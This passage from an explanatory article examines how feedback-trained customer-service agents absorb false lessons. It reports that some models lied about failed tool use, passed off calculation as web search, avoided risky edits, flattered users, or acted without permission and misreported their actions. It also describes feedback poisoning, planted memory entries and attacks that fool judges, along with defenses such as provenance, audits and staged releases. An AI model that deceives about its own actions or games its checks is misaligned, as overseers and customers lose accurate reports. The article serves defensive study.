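Collecting more feedback would reduce the effect of the attack but not of the shared mistake. With ten times as many honest ratings on gift cards, there would be 400 correct ratings against the attacker's 60 false ones, and J would rise to 0.74. To prevent that rise, the attacker would have to submit ten times as many false ratings too. With ten times as many ratings on discounts, 60% would still be wrong, because honest users would keep making the same mistake, and J would stay at −0.2.

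Sincere mistakes are also harder to filter out. Developers can limit how much any one account counts, as the next section explains, so an attacker may need many new accounts. The attacker may also send similar or oddly phrased requests, or rate many answers in a short time. The mistaken customers have real orders, use their own words, and complain throughout the year. Agreement among independent customers normally makes feedback more believable. A filter that removed ratings that disagreed with the majority would remove those from the 40% who are right.

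Each sincere mistake may even change the model more than an attacker's rating does. The attacker in Hillel's experiments needed contrived requests to obtain false answers, and the effect was weaker when the model was later asked the plain question. A mistaken customer asks the plain question herself, and if she approves a wrong answer, the result is an ordinary question paired with a false answer and a good label. The attacker with direct access to the data had to write such examples by hand. The 97% and 93% from that experiment might be better evidence about shared mistakes than about attacks by ordinary users. This is only an inference, since the experiments did not include sincere users, and it applies only if the agent already gives the wrong answer fairly often, as an agent that gives in to insistent customers probably would.

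An attacker could also lead customers to make the same mistake, for instance by spreading a false claim online about the shop's refund policy. The customers who then complained would have real accounts and orders, and would believe what they wrote.

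## Safeguards before and after an update

Developers can catch some false feedback before training, but other errors appear only during testing or once customers start using the new agent. Suppose the shop wants to retrain its agent on 5,000 refund conversations from one week. The table shows what happens to the batch at each check, using invented numbers.

| Check | Left out | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
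| All refund conversations | – | 5,000 |
| The reaction is unclear | 2,900 | 2,100 |
| The reaction states a personal preference | 250 | 1,850 |
| The order record contradicts the customer | 120 | 1,730 |
| The account has reached its limit | 130 | 1,600 |
| The judge labels the attempt bad | 400 | 1,200 |

Less than a quarter of the conversations become lessons. The checks exclude some useful conversations even when nobody makes a mistake.

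### Recording where a lesson came from

For later checks to work, the shop has to store with each label the account and conversation behind it, the tool results, the version of the judge, and the checkpoint that served the customer. This record, called *provenance*, doesn't prevent errors by itself, but if the shop later discovers a fraudster's account or a faulty judge, it can find every lesson that came from it. If those lessons were trained into the model's weights, the shop can use the record only to identify which data to leave out. It still has to restore a checkpoint from before the bad batch and train again on the rest.

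An agent with a memory can also use the record while it works. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this with a simulated office assistant that handled invoices and reports over 60 sessions. Some documents contained planted items that a later request depended on, such as a false bank account for a supplier. In the first condition, memories had no source. In the second, the model could see which memories came from the user and which from outside documents. In the third, software also prevented the user's statements from being merged with outside information, and it asked the user to confirm before a payment or message relied on an outside source.

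The table shows four of the six models. The last three columns come from runs without an attacker and give the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attacks that worked, no sources | Sources shown | Rules enforced | Completed alone, no sources | Sources shown | Rules enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
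| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Showing the source was enough for some models but did little for Llama. A company that relies on labels alone therefore depends on how its model treats them, which could change with the next model. Enforcing the rules required one exchange with the user for each outside fact, the first time the agent needed it. There were 15 such facts in 105 requests, so every model ended up at 86%. With labels but no enforcement, the careful models needed more exchanges, because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted entries and marked the result untrusted, so the models asked the same questions again.

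The few successful attacks on Llama under enforcement all relied on approval from the simulated user, who approved one in ten false confirmations. When that user approved half of them, 15% of the attacks worked. Real people may be less careful than that, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts let through 86% of dangerous commands. The planted texts were also simple templates that didn't adapt to the defense.

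When an agent summarizes its memories, it can lose track of their sources, so text from a stranger's email may end up looking like something the user said. The defense in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore relies on source records that the platform keeps, not on the wording of the summary.

Another approach is to judge a memory by its content. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues proposed a defense that stores only entries with a high trust score and reduces trust in them as they age. But *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a false memory can get a high score by sounding confident. It proposes scoring the source and the content separately and using the lower score, so that confident wording can't make up for a doubtful source. Relying on age also has a drawback. Motwani found that deleting old outside entries removed legitimate facts along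 with planted ones.

### Checking facts and setting preferences aside

When a customer writes "I paid $60, not $40", the shop can check the order record. The record doesn't depend on what customers believe, so checking it can catch an honest mistake even when many customers share it.

Nothing in the text distinguishes a false price from a true one, so a filter needs something outside the text to compare the price with. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory of past chats, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test stopped none of the 360 false statements.

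*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that memory defenses can act when the agent stores text, when it retrieves the text, or just before it acts on it. Because the filter had failed at storage, Karunanidhi then tried ranking memories from trusted sources higher at retrieval. The default setting had no measurable effect. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4%. A shop that must act on some of its suppliers' emails would have the same problem. Karunanidhi suggests capping the number of retrieved memories from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

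The memory system that Tablan and colleagues studied also gives priority to outside evidence. The agent is instructed to follow the bank's policy documents if they conflict with a stored lesson, and a lesson may include an explanation only if a tool result supports it. The agent can save lessons only after a conversation ends, which keeps it from storing a confident mistake it made partway through. These rules are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them separately, and its feedback contained no errors for them to catch.

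Each kind of claim needs its own independent check, which takes work to build, and the record the check relies on may be wrong. Some complaints, such as one about a rude tone, have no record to consult.

Preferences don't need this check, because the shop can keep each one in that customer's own file. Li and colleagues' experiments support this separation. Each customer then has to state even a common preference herself, though the shop could change the default after many unrelated customers have asked for the same thing. Counting customers would be a poor way to test a fact, however, because most customers may misunderstand the refund rules.

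### Leaving unclear reactions unlabelled

*Abstention*, giving no label when the reaction doesn't show whether the agent succeeded, removes the most examples from the batch. The agent then learns nothing from silence, a polite goodbye or a payment outage. Kongsilp's stricter reader of reactions worked this way. It let through far fewer failures that drew a polite reaction, but it also missed more real successes.

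Abstention also biases the data towards customers who give feedback. The shop can partly correct this by checking a sample of conversations without feedback by hand.

Giving doubtful labels a low weight can work better than dropping them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool approved were correct. Using the tool's verdicts to weight a vote among a model's answers beat an ordinary majority vote on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made training worse. The shop would find the weighted vote hard to copy because it usually has only one attempt at each request.

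### Limiting each user's influence

In the earlier gift-card attack, 60 false ratings outnumbered 40 honest ones and pushed the Youden index to −0.2. If the honest ratings came from 40 customers and the false ones from six accounts, counting at most two ratings per account would keep all 40 honest ratings but only 12 false ones. The index would rise to (40 − 12) / (40 + 12) = 0.54. An attacker with 30 accounts could get all 60 counted again, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to create. The limit also reduces the influence of regular customers, who may know the agent best.

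*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a limit on an attacker's influence for one training method. If s users give preferences in each of b rounds and an attacker controls m of them per round, the probability that the attacker changes the final model is at most

(2m + 1) × b / √(2πs)

With a million users and ten rounds, an attacker who controls ten preferences per round has at most an 8% chance of changing the model. With 100 per round, the limit is 80%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, but it doesn't apply to methods such as KTO or GRPO. It also needs many users, so it would give little protection on a subject that only 40 customers rate.

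Another option is to give more weight to people whose past ratings were reliable. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested this with data from the social network X, where users rate explanatory notes that others attach to posts. It corrupted the ratings of up to 100,000 of 172,780 active raters. A third of the corrupted raters voted along political lines, a third at random, and a third always "helpful". Their average reliability score was between 0.46 and 0.63, depending on how many there were. Honest raters scored about 1 when the fewest raters were corrupted, and well above the corrupted raters in every test. However, the corrupted raters didn't coordinate. Customers who share a mistake about discounts agree with one another, so a similar method might rate them as reliable.

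New accounts are a particular weakness because they have no history to judge. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tested a defense for search rankings in which users exchange models trained on their own clicks. Against an attack designed to defeat it, the defense at first gave the poisoned models more weight than the honest ones. With a small modification, it gave the honest models more weight, but only after about 12,000 sessions.

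### Keeping the judge separate from the learner

When a model judges its own work, its standards change every time it learns, and Kongsilp's self-judging agents got worse within two weeks. The shop should therefore use a judge whose weights don't change with the agent's. This requires extra computing, and the judge can still make mistakes that the agent learns to exploit.

Developers can search for such mistakes and train the judge to resist them. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers found short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on them. The average number of false accepts during the agent's training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a single round of such training is not enough, because a new search found other text that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of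 the time.

A separate reviewer can also damage correct work. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a second model reviewed an agent's tool calls before they ran. The best reviewer corrected 36.8% of the wrong calls but spoiled 11.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, a reviewer helps only if the agent is right less than about 76% of the time, because a more accurate agent makes too few errors for the corrections to outweigh the damage. The rates can't hold for every task, though, because an agent that was already right 90.9% of the time on the main set of tasks improved slightly, to 91.8%. In customer-service tests, a reviewer raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%, but only telecom results improved, while airline and retail results fell slightly. The agent and reviewers date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates will differ for current models.

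### Auditing the accepted lessons

The shop now has 1,200 accepted lessons. Before training, it picks 300 at random and asks employees to compare each one with the order, the policy and the payment that actually arrived. They find 24 failures (8%).

Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

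where p is the rate in the sample (0.08), n is the size of the sample (300), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 5% to 12%, so the whole batch probably contains between 65 and 140 false lessons. Making the interval half as wide would take about four times as many checks, which here means all 1,200 lessons.

Even if the employees had found no failures, the batch could still contain some. At a true failure rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the shop could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%.

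The average failure rate can also hide a problem with one type of order. Suppose 30 of the 300 lessons involve a discount code, and 18 of the 24 failures are among them. The failure rate is 60% for discount orders and about 2% for all the others. The shop should leave out the discount lessons and find out why the judge accepts them, even though an overall rate of 8% might have seemed acceptable. Because the sample contains only accepted lessons, it can't be used to estimate how many successes the judge rejected. To estimate the Youden index, the shop also has to check some of the 400 rejected attempts.

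An audit of the judge is out of date once the agent changes, because the new version makes different mistakes and the judge may be worse at detecting them. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge accepted 32% of wrong answers at first but 83% when a stronger model wrote them. That judge had no reference answers to compare with, and the researchers measured it outside training, so the figures may not carry over to other judges. They do show that the same judge's error rate can change a great deal when a different model writes the answers.

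Checking lessons takes employees' time, and some evidence comes late. A team that updates its agent several times a day could check a few dozen lessons every day and watch for changes in the error rate, instead of running a large audit before each update.

Audits can also help developers decide which checks to repair. Gupta and Joshi note that in Zhang's study of programming exercises, checking 16 sample answers per task predicted where incomplete tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the cases in which wrong programs passed.

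### Limits during training

Some false lessons will get through every check, so the shop also limits the damage they can do. A KL penalty that keeps the new model close to a trusted earlier one slows damage from every kind of error, but it also slows the learning of correct lessons. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods like this can delay the collapse of a model that learns from its own judgments, but they can't correct a wrong consensus.

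Developers can also limit the influence of individual examples. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, studied attackers who swap the better and worse answers in the pairs used for DPO. For a simple kind of model, the most that a swap can change an update is

impact = β × ‖ψ(x, better) − ψ(x, worse)‖

where ψ turns a request x and an answer into a list of numbers describing them, and β is the DPO setting described earlier. The impact is the same whichever answer has the "better" label. A developer can therefore find the pairs that would do the most damage if someone had swapped them, without knowing whether anyone has, and remove them or reduce their weight.

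The researchers swapped 48,000 of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on correct pairs (0 means no difference). When the attacker swapped the pairs with the largest impact, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary DPO. Removing the 48,000 highest-impact pairs reduced it to 0.018, and lowering their weight reduced it to 0.064. Adding a penalty for moving away from the earlier model made both results worse. The defense was much less effective against an attacker who chose pairs to push the model towards a particular target. With the penalty in place, removing pairs reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118.

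This defense needs an upper limit on the number of false pairs, which the shop has to guess. The guarantee fails if the guess is too low, but a guess that is too high throws away good data, which can do more harm than the attack when the attack is small. The defense also removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which are the ones the agent can learn the most from. For the shop, these might include a refund message paired with a refusal. The theory covers only simple models, though early tests have used small neural networks.

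Another safeguard is to mix in examples with verified outcomes, although Egashira and colleagues needed a large number of them to prevent collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that in models that learn from their own majority vote, verified labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the model tasks it couldn't complete, for instance by disabling its tools, and rewarding it for admitting this. When tools failed in a web-browsing test, GPT-5's reasoning model was deceptive in 11% of cases, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. Other differences between the models may also have contributed. Still, such targeted examples seem better suited to stopping lies about failed refunds than general safety data, which did little to reduce manipulation in the agents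 that Williams and colleagues trained. The shop could break its payment tool in a simulation and reward the agent for telling the customer that the refund failed.

### Testing what nobody rated

Before release, the shop needs tests of behavior that the ratings don't cover. It could check whether the agent reports a failed refund when the customer can't see the error, whether it completes refunds instead of asking repeated questions, and whether it pays a $900 refund that a manager has approved. These tests must stay out of the training data, or the agent may learn to pass them without learning the behavior. Jackson and colleagues test Composer with Cursor's own CursorBench and other tests.

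Such tests find only problems that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for others. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Software then searches the new answers for problems. The company studied about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often 20 kinds of bad behavior would occur after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so the estimate for a problem that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages might be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were around tenfold. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search.

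Models seem unable to tell replayed conversations from real ones, which makes it harder for them to behave well only during tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the tasks in traditional benchmarks as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Agents are harder to test by replay, because the shop can't pay a real customer again each time. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original files and records of past tool calls. A model asked to spot the simulated runs mistook them for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the files and records, the figure was 11.6%.

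OpenAI's method can't reliably measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also replays only one answer, so it could miss an agent that gradually talks a customer out of a refund. And customers may ask a new agent for things they never asked the old one.

### Releasing the update in stages

Next, the shop gives the new agent to a small share of its customers. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a short trial can miss rare problems. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 conversations, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in the first 500.

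A comparison group helps the shop separate the update's effect from other changes, such as the rush of returns after a holiday. The shop could keep 5% of its customers on the last checkpoint it audited and never train on their feedback. It should compare the two groups by checked outcomes instead of ratings, which misled OpenAI in its A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

The shop would have to check about 3,200 refunds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct refunds from 92% to 90%. About 170 in each group would give it the same chance of detecting a fall to 82%. Small declines are therefore easy to miss, and they can add up when updates are frequent.

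Alarms on how often the agent does certain things take less work, because they need no labels. If the agent normally issues a refund in 62% of 1,000 daily conversations, chance alone would rarely move the daily figure by more than three percentage points, so a drop to 55% is worth investigating. Cursor monitored Composer's editing rate and discovered that the model was avoiding risky edits. The shop could also set an alarm for messages that announce a refund when the payment log contains none. But a change in prices or the season can trigger false alarms, and the refund-rate alarm won't go off if the agent issues the usual number of refunds in the wrong amounts.

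If an alarm is correct, the shop can restore the previous checkpoint. While it prepares the rollback, it can also change the agent's written instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, though OpenAI says such instructions affect a model less than training does. The shop can also delete all lessons from a bad source from the agent's memory, if it recorded the sources. At the end of Motwani's runs, deleting the malicious documents' entries removed every planted memory when entries had source labels. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted memories that the models had saved remained. Motwani didn't measure how many useful memories the deletion removed.

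Researchers have run experiments on source rules, reliability weights, trained judges and verified examples, but usually against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The evidence for staged releases, comparison groups, alarms and rollbacks comes mostly from companies that use them. These companies sometimes describe a problem the safeguards caught, but their accounts don't show how many problems the safeguards missed.

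### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and nobody could measure the problem exactly. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a release directly.

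OpenAI also said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It planned to improve its offline tests and A/B experiments, test more thoroughly whether models follow its published behavior rules, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

The GPT-5 system card reports that OpenAI later scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These results are good evidence that the new model flattered users less, but they reflect a change in training and don't show whether the new release process would catch the next problem. OpenAI doesn't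 say whether a different grader scored the tests. If the same one did, any flattery it failed to recognize would have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. It also added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The promise to block releases seems to have had some effect. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. There is no public evidence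 that user feedback caused either problem.

### When every check shares the mistake

Suppose again that 60% of the shop's customers believe a refund should be the list price even if they used a discount code. The employees who audit the lessons read the policy on the same confusing web page, so they approve the wrong refunds too. The expected answers in the release tests come from refunds those employees approved. Customers in the comparison group are just as satisfied when their refunds are too large, the number of refunds stays the same, and no account has submitted too many ratings, so the update passes every check.

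More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of false lessons and their errors are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they have misread the same rule, both may miss the same 10%, and the second review catches nothing new. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that the verdicts of nine leading language models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

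To find the mistake, the shop needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same reading of the policy. An accountant who compares refunds with the original payments would notice that some customers got back more than they had paid. The shop could also add refunds with known answers to the audit without telling the employees. If the employees approved most of the wrong refunds that involved a discount code, the shop would know not to trust their verdicts on discounts. But someone has to know the right answers and think of including discounts. An error that nobody suspects and leaves no trace in the accounts, such as wrongly advising customers against seeking a refund, could remain in the agent for a long time.
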